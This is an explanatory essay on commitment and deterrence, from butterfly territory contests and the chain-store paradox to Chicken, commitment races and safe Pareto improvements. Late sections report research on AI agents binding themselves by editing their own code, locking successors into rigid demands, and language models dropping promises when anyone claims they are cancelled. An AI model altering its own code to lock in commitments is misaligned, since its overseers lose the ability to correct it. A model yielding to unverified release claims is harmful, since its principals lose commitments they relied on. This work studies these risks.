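Nick Davies carried out the best-known field test in the summer of 1976, in Wytham Woods near Oxford. He noticed that male speckled wood butterflies perched in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor. When another male arrived, the two flew upwards in a brief spiral, and the newcomer left.

Davies caught several hundred of the butterflies and marked them with felt-tip pens. To find out whether the newcomers wanted the sunny patches, he removed the owners. Each time, a newcomer settled in the vacant patch and began to defend it. He then released the original owner, which might have held the patch for hours before its capture. The newcomer won every time, even though it had been there for only a few minutes.

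A male kept in a net might lose because captivity has weakened it. To check this, Davies released other netted owners when their patches were empty, and these males quickly took back their patches. His results seemed to fit the bourgeois rule very well, since a minute or two of occupancy was enough to reverse the roles of the two males.

In Sridhar's *Revisiting Davies 1978* (2018), an interview about the study, Davies said that he had been too quick to explain his results by an arbitrary label. Some later researchers proposed that the warmer male wins and that owners had cooled down in the net, but others questioned this. Where sunny patches are scarcer, the brief spirals can turn into long contests, which may show which male is the better flier. Davies came to think that ownership usually goes with some real difference in fighting ability. He still believed that the intruders in his wood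 gave up quickly because another patch would soon be free, and he compared the patches to seats on a bus. *Male speckled wood butterflies fighting*, from Oxford University Press, says outright that biologists have rejected the claim that the resident always wins.

Davies later thought the butterflies were sorting contests by stakes and ability, much as in the four-opponent table. An intruder that can find another patch has little to gain from a fight, and one that can't is more like the undeterrable opponent.

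Kokko and colleagues thought biologists had given up on labels too soon. Earlier models fixed in advance what a territory was worth and what an animal stood to lose by fighting. In their model, both depend on what the other animals do. If fights often kill owners, for example, more territories fall vacant, and an intruder gains more by waiting. When every animal fought at the start, the most likely result was that intruders came to respect owners at least some of the time, even though owners were no stronger. Respect failed to evolve when intruders had little to lose because their lives were short and they had few chances to find a territory.

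Kokko and colleagues' model did not eliminate the paradoxical rule, which is stable wherever complete respect for owners is stable. Which rule the population reaches depends on where it starts. They also found the experimental evidence inconclusive, because many experiments can't separate an animal's motivation to fight from the result of the contest. So they describe how a label could settle fights without any difference in strength, but leave open how often it does.

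### The chain-store paradox

An animal that follows the bourgeois rule fights when it owns a territory and yields when it is the intruder. If its neighbours follow the same rule, they will respect its territory even if it has yielded elsewhere. A firm or a government often faces challengers who have no such shared rule, and who watch how it treats others to guess how it will treat them.

The standard example comes from the economist Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), which describes a chain of shops with a potential competitor in each town. Suppose there are 20 towns. The competitors decide one after another whether to open a rival shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives the game payoffs of the following kind.

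| | Chain gets | Competitor gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitor stays out** | 2 | 0 |
| **Competitor enters, chain shares** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Competitor enters, chain fights** | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to frighten off, so it will share, and the last competitor will enter. A fight in the town before that can't change what happens in the last town, so the chain will share there too. The same reasoning works back to the first town. Every competitor enters and the chain never fights, even though fighting the first few seems an obvious way to frighten off the rest. The chain ends up with 0 when it might have had as much as 40.

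This reasoning holds whatever the chain does. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) pointed out that even if the chain had fought every previous competitor, the next one should still expect it to share. Selten found the conflict between this argument and plausible behaviour disturbing, and thought that explaining human behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality.

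The argument assumes that the chain makes a new choice in each town. An updateless chain could adopt a policy of fighting everywhere, including the last town. If competitors could read that policy, they would all stay out and the chain would get 40. The chain could just as easily adopt a policy of fighting in some towns and sharing in others, and competitors who could read it would know what to expect in each town. But if competitors can only observe the chain's past actions, an updateless chain also has to consider what they will infer from those actions.

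### How a reputation works

Kreps and Wilson found that a small doubt about whether the chain is ordinary is enough to make early fights worthwhile. Suppose the competitors think there is a 10% chance that the chain enjoys price wars and always fights, and a 90% chance that it is an ordinary chain with the payoffs in the table. An ordinary chain then has a reason to imitate one that enjoys fighting, because if it ever shares, the competitors know that it is ordinary and every later competitor enters.

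With 20 towns, an ordinary chain would fight any competitor in the first 16, because its reputation is worth much more than one price war would cost. In the 17th it would fight with high enough probability to keep the competitor out. So the first 17 competitors stay away, and the chain gets 34 without fighting anyone.

The reputation weakens as the end approaches. With three towns left, an ordinary chain fights with probability 1/3. The competitor therefore faces a 10% + 90% × 1/3 = 40% chance of a price war. It expects 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 from entering, so it enters. Even if the initial doubt is only one in a thousand, competitors stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

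In Milgrom and Roberts's model, competitors suspect that the chain may be following a rule of always fighting. They also differ in what they could earn elsewhere, and those with the worst alternatives enter even when they are certain to face a price war. Suppose instead that every competitor could earn at least 0.75 elsewhere, compared with 1 from sharing a market and 0 from a price war. If competitors initially see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain follows the rule, a chain that always fights will have to fight at most four of them, however many towns there are. If they see a one-in-a-million chance, it will have to fight at most nine.

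Milgrom and Roberts suggested a real example from the coffee trade. When Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's brand into local markets in the eastern United States, it faced fierce price wars with Maxwell House. They thought these price wars might explain why Procter & Gamble stopped expanding and never entered New York City.

### When giving way to one opponent encourages another

In Kreps and Wilson's model, sharing a market even once ruins the chain's reputation in every remaining town, because the competitors consider only two possibilities, that the chain enjoys fighting everybody or that it is an ordinary chain. If they considered other possibilities, they could draw a different conclusion from the same act.

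Suppose the chain first meets ten local families and then ten foreign firms. The families have no other trade and will open their shops even if the chain is certain to fight. The foreign firms have the payoffs in the table. If the competitors think there is a 10% chance that the chain enjoys fighting *everybody*, sharing with one family would show the foreign firms that the chain is ordinary, and all ten would enter. So an ordinary chain fights all ten families, losing 10, and keeps out the first seven foreign firms, gaining 14, which leaves it with 4.

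Now suppose the competitors think there is a 10% chance that the chain enjoys fighting *foreign firms* but shares with local families as an ordinary chain would. Both kinds of chain would share with the families, so the foreign firms learn nothing from seeing it happen. The chain shares ten times without losing anything, keeps out the same seven firms, and ends up with 14.

The chain has the same decision rule and the same payoffs in both cases. It can safely be selective only if the foreign firms already regard the families as a separate case. In general, fighting one group deters another, and giving way to one encourages another, if the second group thinks the same trait governs how the agent treats both. Someone who pays a kidnapper gives other kidnappers a good reason to try, but gives a business rival very little reason to expect concessions. Milgrom and Roberts warned regulators to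 take predatory pricing seriously where entrants might reasonably regard a firm's markets as similar.

Game theory doesn't determine what the competitors regard as similar. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a modeler could get almost any result from a model of this kind by choosing the small initial doubt cleverly, and they said that game theory would not help with the choice.

Milgrom and Roberts found something similar when they removed the last town, so that the chain faces new competitors forever. Selten's argument starts from the last town, so it no longer applies. In one equilibrium the chain fights everywhere, and in another it never fights. In others it fights everywhere except in a chosen set of towns, such as every hundredth one. Competitors enter the exempt towns and the chain shares with them, but this doesn't encourage anyone to enter the next town. The exempt towns have to be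 rare enough for profits elsewhere to repay the cost of a fight. Milgrom and Roberts considered this variety a defect, because a model that allows so many outcomes predicts nothing. As in Hawk–Dove, the players can use an arbitrary boundary, but the payoffs don't determine where it goes.

The exemption works because everyone knows about it in advance and can count the towns. If the chain shares in town 37 and only then explains that 37 was an exception, competitors learn little, since an ordinary chain would say the same. An exemption that nobody can check has the same weakness. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when threats succeed, cites the United States' public policy of refusing ransom demands from terrorists. Because the policy is public, giving in would damage the government's credibility. If the government paid an ordinary criminal gang, the policy would stay credible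 only if terrorists agreed that the gang was not one of them.

This is a problem for the four-opponent table. The nation does best if it yields to opponents that can't be deterred, but observers may see only that it yielded, and they can't check its estimate of q. Whether an opponent is foreign or was there first is easier to check, but such labels may be poor predictors of whether firmness will work. An agent may therefore have to choose between a boundary that fits its reasons for fighting and one that others can see.

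Even a perfectly visible boundary doesn't help if yielding strengthens the same opponent. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. They describe a government that may prefer war to paying rebels, because the payments would make the rebels a bigger threat. If the rebels' power grows gradually with their wealth and they can keep short-term promises, a series of short peace deals may still be better than war.

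### How wide should the boundary be?

Suppose a nation is equally likely to face each of the four opponents in the table. Its average score is about 0.74 if it commits to retaliating against all of them, about 0.76 if it never retaliates, and about 0.83 if it commits to retaliating only against the deterrable opponent. Committing to retaliate against too wide a class of opponents can therefore be worse than never retaliating, because the fights with the other three lower the average by more than deterring the one opponent raises it.

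A class can also be too narrow to support a reputation. Suppose competitors divide the chain's 20 towns into five groups of four and treat its conduct in one group as irrelevant to the others. With a 10% doubt in each group, only the first competitor in each stays out for certain. The chain then gets 5 × 2 = 10, compared with 34 when one reputation covers all 20 towns. More generally, Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it more often.

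Opponents can also evade a narrow commitment. If Ann refuses to pay blackmailers who write letters but pays those who telephone, the mechanical blackmailer will telephone. Ann then loses $1,000, as she would have without the commitment.

These disadvantages help explain the appeal of a general commitment never to give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that such a policy becomes more attractive as the number of potential extortionists grows, because giving in to one encourages the others. It also distinguishes opposing extortion in general from opposing one particular threat. If people resist only threats against things they themselves care about, someone with unusual values may have to resist alone. People who oppose extortion itself have a reason to help her even if they don't share her values.

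But a general commitment needs a definition of what it covers, and the renaming argument shows that a decision rule won't provide one. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. If a complete egoist would not help by default, such a law is technically extortion, although most people have reason to support it. Someone committed to resisting all extortion would have to decide whether to resist this law. General opposition to extortion may also leave out threats of retaliation, because many people regard those as legitimate.

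### Opponents in disguise

If a nation exempts opponents that it can't deter, a deterrable opponent gains by pretending that it can't be deterred. If the pretence works, the nation's expected score against that opponent falls from 0.95 to 0.65. If the nation can't tell these impostors from opponents that really can't be deterred, it must have one policy for both. Committing to retaliate raises its expected score by 0.30 against each impostor and lowers it by 0.15 against each opponent that really can't be deterred, so it should commit against the whole group if more than a third are impostors.

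But if it does, impostors no longer gain from the disguise, so some will stop pretending, and the exemption may become worth having again. Kreps and Wilson found a similar problem when a chain doesn't know whether competitors would enter even if a price war were certain. If all the competitors are of the same kind and each plays only once, an ordinary chain has a substantial chance of fighting the first few, so that competitors who could be deterred have less reason to pose as ones who couldn't.

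Giving better terms to strong opponents creates the same temptation. Baliga and Sjöström explained that if a country's military strength is private information, a weak country will exaggerate its strength to get a larger share of whatever is in dispute. A larger share must therefore come with a greater risk of war to deter exaggeration. The nation in the table can safely yield to a strong opponent only if it can tell that the opponent really is strong.

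Disguise also matters when the opponent means no harm. Baliga and Sjöström quote Thomas Hobbes, who thought that even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, "because we cannot distinguish them, there is a necessity of suspecting". The table partly supports this. Suppose some of the nation's opponents can be deterred, others are provoked by firmness, and the nation can't tell them apart. Committing gains 0.30 against those it deters and loses 0.13 against those it provokes, so it is better if more than about 30% are deterrable. The nation would then be firm with everyone, even if leaving most of its neighbours alone would have been safer.

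The neighbours have to interpret the nation's preparations too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that building strong counterthreats against every potential extortionist may look exactly like preparing to make threats. A neighbour with no plans to attack may see the new missiles, conclude that they are meant for blackmail, and start building its own.

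## What happens when two agents that will not yield meet?

A neighbour that builds missiles because it fears the nation's missiles may also adopt the nation's policy of retaliating against any attack and refusing any demand. In the earlier examples, Ann's firmness helped her when Ben or the blackmailer adapted to it. If Ben is just as firm and doesn't adapt, they crash.

### Programs that stand firm and programs that look first

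The problem is simplest for programs that can read each other's code, like those of the bank and the robber. Suppose Ann and Ben each write a program to drive for them in Chicken, and each program can run the other. A firm program goes straight whatever the other does. A responsive program first runs the other to find out what it does, then makes the best reply.

| | Ben's program is firm | Ben's program is responsive |
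|---|---|---|
| **Ann's program is firm** | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
| **Ann's program is responsive** | −1, 5 | neither program finishes |

Two responsive programs never start driving, because Ann's program first has to run Ben's, which starts by running Ann's, and so on without end.

The chain ends if each program sometimes acts without looking. If the program has a 5% chance of simply going straight at every level, the chain averages about 20 levels. The best reply to going straight is to swerve, and the best reply to swerving is to go straight, so the moves alternate from level to level. The final move of Ann's program depends on whether its chain has an odd or an even number of levels, which is close to a coin toss. If Ben's program runs a separate chain, the two crash about a quarter of the time.

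DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) assume in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that all programs finish, but collisions still occur. In their example, two people, here called Ann and Ben, have AI assistants arrange a meeting. Meeting in the first slot is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, the second slot is worth 1 to her and 3 to him, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0.

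Ann suspects that Ben's program will accept her slot if her program always insists on it. If the probability of this is r, and otherwise his program always insists on his own slot, then insisting is worth 3r to her and accepting his slot is worth 1. She should insist if r is above one third. If Ben reasons the same way about her and also insists, they don't meet, even though both made the best choice given what they believed.

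Programs that read each other do much better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself solves the game, because both players want the same alternative to mutual betrayal. In Chicken and in the meeting example, the players want different alternatives.

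### The race to commit

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, described the general problem of commitment races in 2019. He considered agents that care only about the consequences of their acts and not about how their incentives came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat, unless it has a reputation to protect. When two of these agents meet, each has a reason to commit before the other does.

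If Ben works out today that Ann will bind herself tomorrow, and adapts to that, she has in effect moved first even though her commitment comes later. Thinking about Ann is therefore risky for Ben, because he may discover a commitment and then give way to it. He can avoid this by binding himself before he has thought about her at all, but at that point he is least likely to have noticed that she might do the same, or that they could toss a coin to decide who gets the road.

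Suppose that neither driver can see whether the other is bound. If neither is, they toss a coin to decide who goes straight, which is worth (5 − 1)/2 = 2 to each. If only one is bound, the other swerves. Let s be the probability that Ben is not bound. For Ann,

binding herself is worth 5s − 100(1 − s), and

staying free is worth 2s − (1 − s).

Ann does better by binding herself if s is above 99/102, or about 97%. If each driver is 98% sure that the other is still free, both bind themselves and are certain to crash. When the crash is milder, binding is the better choice at lower values of s too. If each driver lost only 5 in a crash, Ann would bind herself whenever s was above 57%.

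The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. By the time they find out, both have locked in their demands, which total 120% of the resource.

More intelligence doesn't necessarily help. A brilliant Ann who knows that a dull Ben has bound himself to go straight will swerve if she considers only the consequences of each act from then on, so Ben benefits from her understanding of him. And if Ann commits herself today, becoming wiser next year won't release her. Kokotajlo worried that AI systems might be able to bind themselves just by changing their own code, perhaps at an early stage when they still reason badly about each other.

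Ann could make her commitment conditional, for example by going straight unless Ben is already bound to do the same. That avoids the crash, but it rewards him for binding himself, much as the nation's exemption for undeterrable opponents rewarded impostors.

### Would capable agents reward early commitment?

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only among agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who appears committed. If Ann responds to Ben's demand the same way no matter how early he committed to it, he gains nothing by committing sooner. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto paraphrases Yudkowsky as holding that superintelligent agents would surely be clever enough to coordinate on an outcome that neither could improve for itself without making the other worse off.

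Being updateless doesn't settle whose policy adapts to whose, even though an updateless agent seems well placed to avoid the race because it doesn't need to bind itself in advance. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni grants that being updateless may prevent careless commitments, such as those of an agent that never thought of a compromise. But an updateless Ann won't let Ben's demand influence her own, since that would reduce her bargaining power, and an updateless Ben won't let her demand influence his. They again choose at the same time without seeing each other's choice, and each goes straight if it is confident enough that the other will swerve.

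If Ann and Ben knew that their decision procedures would give the same output, they would have no reason to race. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash, so both would swerve or agree to toss the coin. DiGiovanni doubts that this describes many real pairs of agents. Two agents can use the same decision theory and still model the situation differently, attend to different evidence and take different shortcuts, so Ann's output wouldn't determine Ben's.

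Soto regards the difficulty as a trade-off that no agent can fully escape. An agent that learns about its opponent can choose the best reply, but the opponent can exploit that. An agent that refuses to learn keeps its bargaining power, but it acts on poor information and may be stuck with any mistaken beliefs it started with. An agent can't look at everything first and then decide what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it saw.

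DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones. Kokotajlo is also fairly optimistic. He pointed out that if many agents resist exploitation, bullying mostly leads to damaging fights, which gives agents an incentive not to commit early. Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, was less sure that any good solution exists. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory.

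Much of the disagreement is therefore about the agents that Ann will meet. She can safely ignore early commitments if nearly all of these agents adapt to her, but not if many of them reason that she will adapt to *them*.

### Giving in some of the time

Yudkowsky recommends sometimes accepting an unfair offer in the Ultimatum Game, rather than always refusing. In this game, Ben proposes how to divide $10 and Ann accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose she thinks $5 each is fair and he offers her $4. He has no reason to offer more if she always accepts, but both lose a deal worth having if she always refuses. Yudkowsky proposes that she accept with a probability just under 5/6. Ben then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so he would do better to offer an even split. If he offers only $1, she accepts with a probability just under 5/9, and he again expects slightly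 less than $5.

The same method works in Chicken. The fair coin gives each driver 2. Suppose Ben refuses to toss it and binds himself to going straight. If Ann swerves with probability p, he expects 5p − 100(1 − p), which is below 2 as long as p is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. So she swerves 97% of the time:

Ben gets 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, and

Ann gets 0.97 × (−1) − 0.03 × 100 = −3.97.

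Ben would have done better with the coin. Ann loses far less than the 100 she would lose by never swerving, but more than the 1 she would lose by always swerving.

Whether this extra loss is worth accepting depends on the share of opponents, c, who are bound whatever Ann does. Suppose the rest exploit a driver who always swerves but toss the coin with one who doesn't. Always swerving is then worth −1 to Ann. Graded refusal is worth 2(1 − c) − 3.97c, which is better if c is below about 50%. Never swerving for an opponent who refuses the coin is worth 2(1 − c) − 100c, which is better than always swerving only if c is below about 3%. Grading the refusal therefore makes firmness worthwhile at a much higher c, but Ann still needs some other way to estimate c.

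She also needs to know how bad a crash would be for Ben. If he would lose only 10, she has to crash 20% of the time to keep him from profiting, and her expected result falls to −20.8. If he prefers a crash to a fair coin toss, no probability of refusal will make him choose the coin toss. When her die roll requires a crash, she must decide whether to go through with it, just as a nation must decide whether to retaliate after deterrence has failed.

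### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

In these calculations, Ann and Ben both know that a 50/50 coin flip is fair. Suppose instead that the road runs mostly through Ben's land, and he sincerely believes that he should go straight three times in four. A lottery with those odds is worth 3.5 to him and 0.5 to Ann. He won't accept anything else, so if Ann refuses it, they crash.

Ann still thinks Ben deserves only 2, so she accepts his lottery 98.5% of the time. Ben then gets about 1.95. Ann gets 0.985 × 0.5 − 0.015 × 100, or about −1.01, slightly worse than if she had always swerved. If Ann insists on the even coin instead, Ben applies the same method. He thinks she deserves 0.5, so he accepts the coin 98.5% of the time, and they both get about 0.47.

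Either could end the crashes by adopting the other's idea of fairness. If Ben adopts Ann's, they get 2 each. If Ann adopts Ben's, she gets 0.5 and he gets 3.5. Each would rather the other changed, so each has a reason to commit to a standard of fairness first.

Such a disagreement needn't come from greed or ignorance. Suppose Ann and Ben must agree on how to split 100 litres of water or get none, and Ben has room to store only 50. Nash's bargaining solution chooses the split that gives the largest product when the two shares are multiplied, 50 litres each. A rival formula by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gives each person the same fraction of the most they could get. Ann then gets about 67 litres and Ben 33, two thirds of their respective maximums. If Ann insists on the second formula and Ben on the first, they demand 117 litres between them and get none.

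Kokotajlo imagined two agents that resist unfair demands by committing to punish bullies heavily. One uses Nash's formula to decide what counts as bullying, and the other uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's. When they meet years later, each judges the other to be a bully, and they go to war.

Yudkowsky suggested a way for such agents to compromise. Each starts with the split it considers fair, then makes a series of concessions that reduce its own share a lot and the other's a little. Suppose that for every 10 litres Ann gives up, Ben loses one, and vice versa. Starting from their two formulas, they settle at about 48 litres for Ann and 31 for Ben. They waste about 20 litres but avoid a fight. If Ann had opened by demanding 80 litres, they would have settled at about 47 and 17, so she would have gained nothing by asking for more.

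DiGiovanni agrees that this works if both take part, but argues that one of them may prefer not to. Suppose Ben is confident that Ann will back down without the procedure, and he doesn't mind a fight very much. If he joins, she knows that they will avoid the worst kind of fight, so she may open with a higher demand than she would otherwise dare to make. He therefore stays out. She could promise not to demand more if he joins, but to check that promise he would have to know what she would have demanded if he had stayed out.

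### Making a clash less costly

Two agents that can't agree on who should yield may still agree to make a clash less damaging. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an empty desert with oil under it. Each appoints an expert delegate to decide whether to demand the desert. If both delegates send armies, a devastating war follows.

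The countries could instead tell their delegates to send only a political leader, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. They might do this by paying the delegates according to the second column below.

| | Armies: value to the countries | Leaders: value to the delegates | Leaders: value to the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand the desert** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
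| **Only Aliceland demands it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands as before. If they would have gone to war, the leaders now quarrel in the desert and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, nothing changes. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, and this one is safe because that holds however the delegates would have played. The countries don't need to agree on what is fair or work out the default outcome that made threats hard to define.

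This result assumes that the delegates never choose an option when another would be better for them whatever the other side does, which rules out sending an unarmed leader in the original game. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

The instructions must also bind both countries, and each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. If Aliceland sent an unarmed leader and Bobbesia sent an army, Aliceland would get −5 and Bobbesia 5.

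The delegates have to keep treating a clash as a disaster. Suppose Ann and Ben fitted their cars with bumpers that cut the loss in a crash from 100 to 10, and changed nothing else. Ann would then go straight if she thought Ben was more than 64% likely to swerve, whereas before she had to be 95% sure. Crashes would be milder but could become more common.

### Who would agree to it?

Either side may reject a change that would leave everyone better off, because showing a willingness to soften conflict might invite tougher demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied this problem with programs that renegotiate. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their original policies. If the result is wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep to their original policies. In the meeting example, both assistants could still insist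 on their own slots but fall back on the third slot if they clash, so each person would get 1 instead of 0.

They proved that under certain conditions each player does at least as well by using some program of this kind. Each can also expect at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, where nobody could gain without someone else losing. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1. The conditions include being able to read the other program exactly and believing that it won't punish a willingness to renegotiate. The players may still do no better than this minimum, and they may disagree about which improvement to adopt.

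The Center on Long-Term Risk has since identified weaknesses in this argument. One of the paper's algorithms offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The existing proofs also assume that agents commit independently, but in a race to commit, one may announce first. The demands that agents bring to the agreement matter too. An agent might pass the obvious test by demanding 60% whether or not the other side joins, but it might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the other side would refuse. Researchers still disagree about whether the other side should object to that.

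Ordinary Chicken is difficult for the original method because neither driver has a spare option like the unarmed leader. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) starts with a version in which Ben has an extra option, conceding. Conceding gives Ann 8 and Ben 0. Ben would never choose it, because it is always worse for him than swerving. Before driving, each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. They have bound themselves to act on the result and make payments according to it.

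| What they write | Value if they drove that way | Value under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both write "dare"** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only Ann writes "dare"** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only Ben writes "dare"** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both write "swerve"** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only Ann writes "dare", Ben concedes and she gives him 3 of her 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance that they crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve, for an average payoff of −2. Every payoff in the last column is half the original plus 2.5, so neither has a reason to write something other than what they would have done on the road.

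Payments can help even without a spare option, as long as the game isn't too symmetrical. When it is too symmetrical, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outsider. Suppose the payoffs are those in the middle column and conceding isn't possible. Every outcome has a total of 6 except the crash, which has a total of −18. The drivers agree never to crash. If both write "dare", they instead pay the difference of 24 to whoever holds a ticket. Each still ends up with −9, as in a crash, but the ticket holder receives what the crash would have destroyed. Ann and Ben sell the ticket in advance and keep the money whatever happens. A buyer who thinks each will write "dare" one time in six expects both to do so one time in 36, and will pay up to 24/36, or two thirds of a unit.

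Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made such improvements much more common and more valuable in randomly generated two-player games. Payments also tended to make it harder to choose between the improvements, because the players could disagree about how much should be paid. Two earlier papers extended the idea. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses commitments that others can verify afterwards, and *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) is about when someone can tell that one game is better for its players than another without predicting how they will play either.

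### Promises made by AI agents

These proposals all need agents that can bind themselves and show that they have done so. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that an AI agent's bare promise is worth little, because people can start and stop such agents freely and the agents may have no lasting reputation to lose. It develops contracts that language-model agents negotiate and carry out themselves. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) tests agents in negotiations where each binding commitment limits what they can do later. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement. Its researchers have found that most models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements even after reading about them.

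A commitment also has to hold when people try to talk the agent out of it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) placed language models in a simulated workplace chat where various people tried to cancel or restore promises. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it. Larger models, and those that reasoned before answering, dropped a promise when anyone told them directly that it was cancelled. If such models treat threats the same way, Ben could escape Ann's threat by telling her agent that it no longer applied.

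## Do an agent's values or its decision rule choose its enemies?

If Ann would rather crash than give way, she wants to carry out her threat, so she needs neither a binding commitment nor an unusual decision rule to stand firm. She behaves just like an FDT agent when her opponent can be deterred, but differently when the opponent can't be.

### Two reasons to go straight

Suppose that in the Chicken table Ann hates losing so much that a crash is worth 0 to her instead of −100. She now does better by going straight whatever Ben does, because 0 is better than −1 if he goes straight and 5 is better than 0 if he swerves. The same holds whenever she values a crash above −1. A CDT agent with such values never swerves and doesn't need to know anything about the other driver.

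If Ann follows FDT and still values a crash at −100, she has to know how Ben responds to her. Suppose again that Ben moves first and swerves if he predicts that Ann wouldn't, and that she has now seen him coming straight at her.

| What Ben is like | CDT agent, crash worth −100 | FDT agent, crash worth −100 | CDT agent, crash worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicts Ann with 99% accuracy** | Swerves | Goes straight | Goes straight |
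| **Predicts Ann with 90% accuracy** | Swerves | Swerves | Goes straight |
| **Can't be deterred, because he is asleep or has bound himself** | Swerves | Swerves | Goes straight |

Against a Ben who can't be deterred, the FDT agent loses 1 and the proud agent crashes. The crash is the better outcome by the proud agent's own values, which put it at 0 and the alternative at −1. Without her pride, she would value the crash at −100 and the alternative still at −1.

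Suppose Ann isn't proud yet but could become so. A share s of the drivers she will meet can't be deterred, and the rest predict her with 99% accuracy. By her present values, being proud is worth 3.95(1 − s) − 100s and always swerving is worth −0.94(1 − s) − s, so pride is better if s is below about 4.7%.

An FDT agent who can tell the two kinds of driver apart does better than a proud CDT agent, because she swerves for those she can't deter. If she can't tell them apart, she must treat them all alike, and she too should stand firm only if s is below 4.7%. In that case, she and the proud CDT agent would fight the same people.

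Decision theory doesn't determine whether Ann ought to be proud. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests whether a drug works but doesn't define what counts as a disease. On this view, a theorist can vary an agent's acts, or its whole decision theory, and see which brings about more of what is valuable, but the standard of value has to come from elsewhere and stay fixed throughout the comparison. If an agent can change its own values, it is harder to say which values to hold fixed.

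### Revising preferences instead of the rule

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks a rational agent should sometimes change its values to get the benefits of firmness. In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992), he keeps the standard rule that an agent should do whatever best serves its current preferences, and applies it to choosing preferences as well as acts. People usually want a thing because of what it is like or what it leads to. MacIntosh adds that someone may have reason to want a thing because *wanting* it would bring about something else they want.

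The nation described earlier wants as few nuclear strikes as possible. Retaliating after an attack doesn't serve that aim, but wanting to retaliate may serve it by preventing the attack. Before any attack, the nation should therefore come to prefer retaliation to restraint in response to one. It acquires this preference as a means to peace, but it then wants retaliation for its own sake, so the preference doesn't disappear just because it fails to prevent an attack.

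In MacIntosh's numerical example, retaliating would certainly cause 50 harms. Coming to want retaliation has a 99% chance of preventing 100 harms and a 1% chance of ending with 100. Its expected benefit is about 98, more than the 50 harms the nation could prevent by holding back. The comparison is generous to his opponents because holding back prevents those 50 harms only if an attack comes.

Before he changed his mind, Gauthier had left the nation's preferences alone and defended acting against them. On his test, the rational act is whatever the best disposition leads to. MacIntosh argued that this test leads to contradictory advice. Before an attack, the nation's best disposition is to retaliate. Just after the attack, while the missiles are still in their silos, its best disposition is to hold back. The nation should therefore both fire and not fire. MacIntosh built this objection on one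 by the philosopher Mark Vorobej, and could find no principled reason to favour the earlier disposition.

A nation that has revised its preferences avoids the contradiction. If it asks after the attack which preferences would serve it best, it already wants to retaliate, so it has no reason to change back. MacIntosh allowed one exception, in which a bystander who cares about the nation's character offers to retaliate on its behalf, but only if it becomes peaceful again. The nation should accept, because giving up its preference for retaliation is now the way to get the retaliation it wants.

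The exact wording of the nation's new preference determines whom it fights. If the nation wants to retaliate against *every* attacker, it will fire even after learning that the enemy would have attacked no matter what the nation did. MacIntosh therefore recommended wanting to retaliate only against attackers whom the nation's readiness could have deterred. He used "deter" to mean making an attack less likely, so an attack doesn't prove that the attacker was undeterrable.

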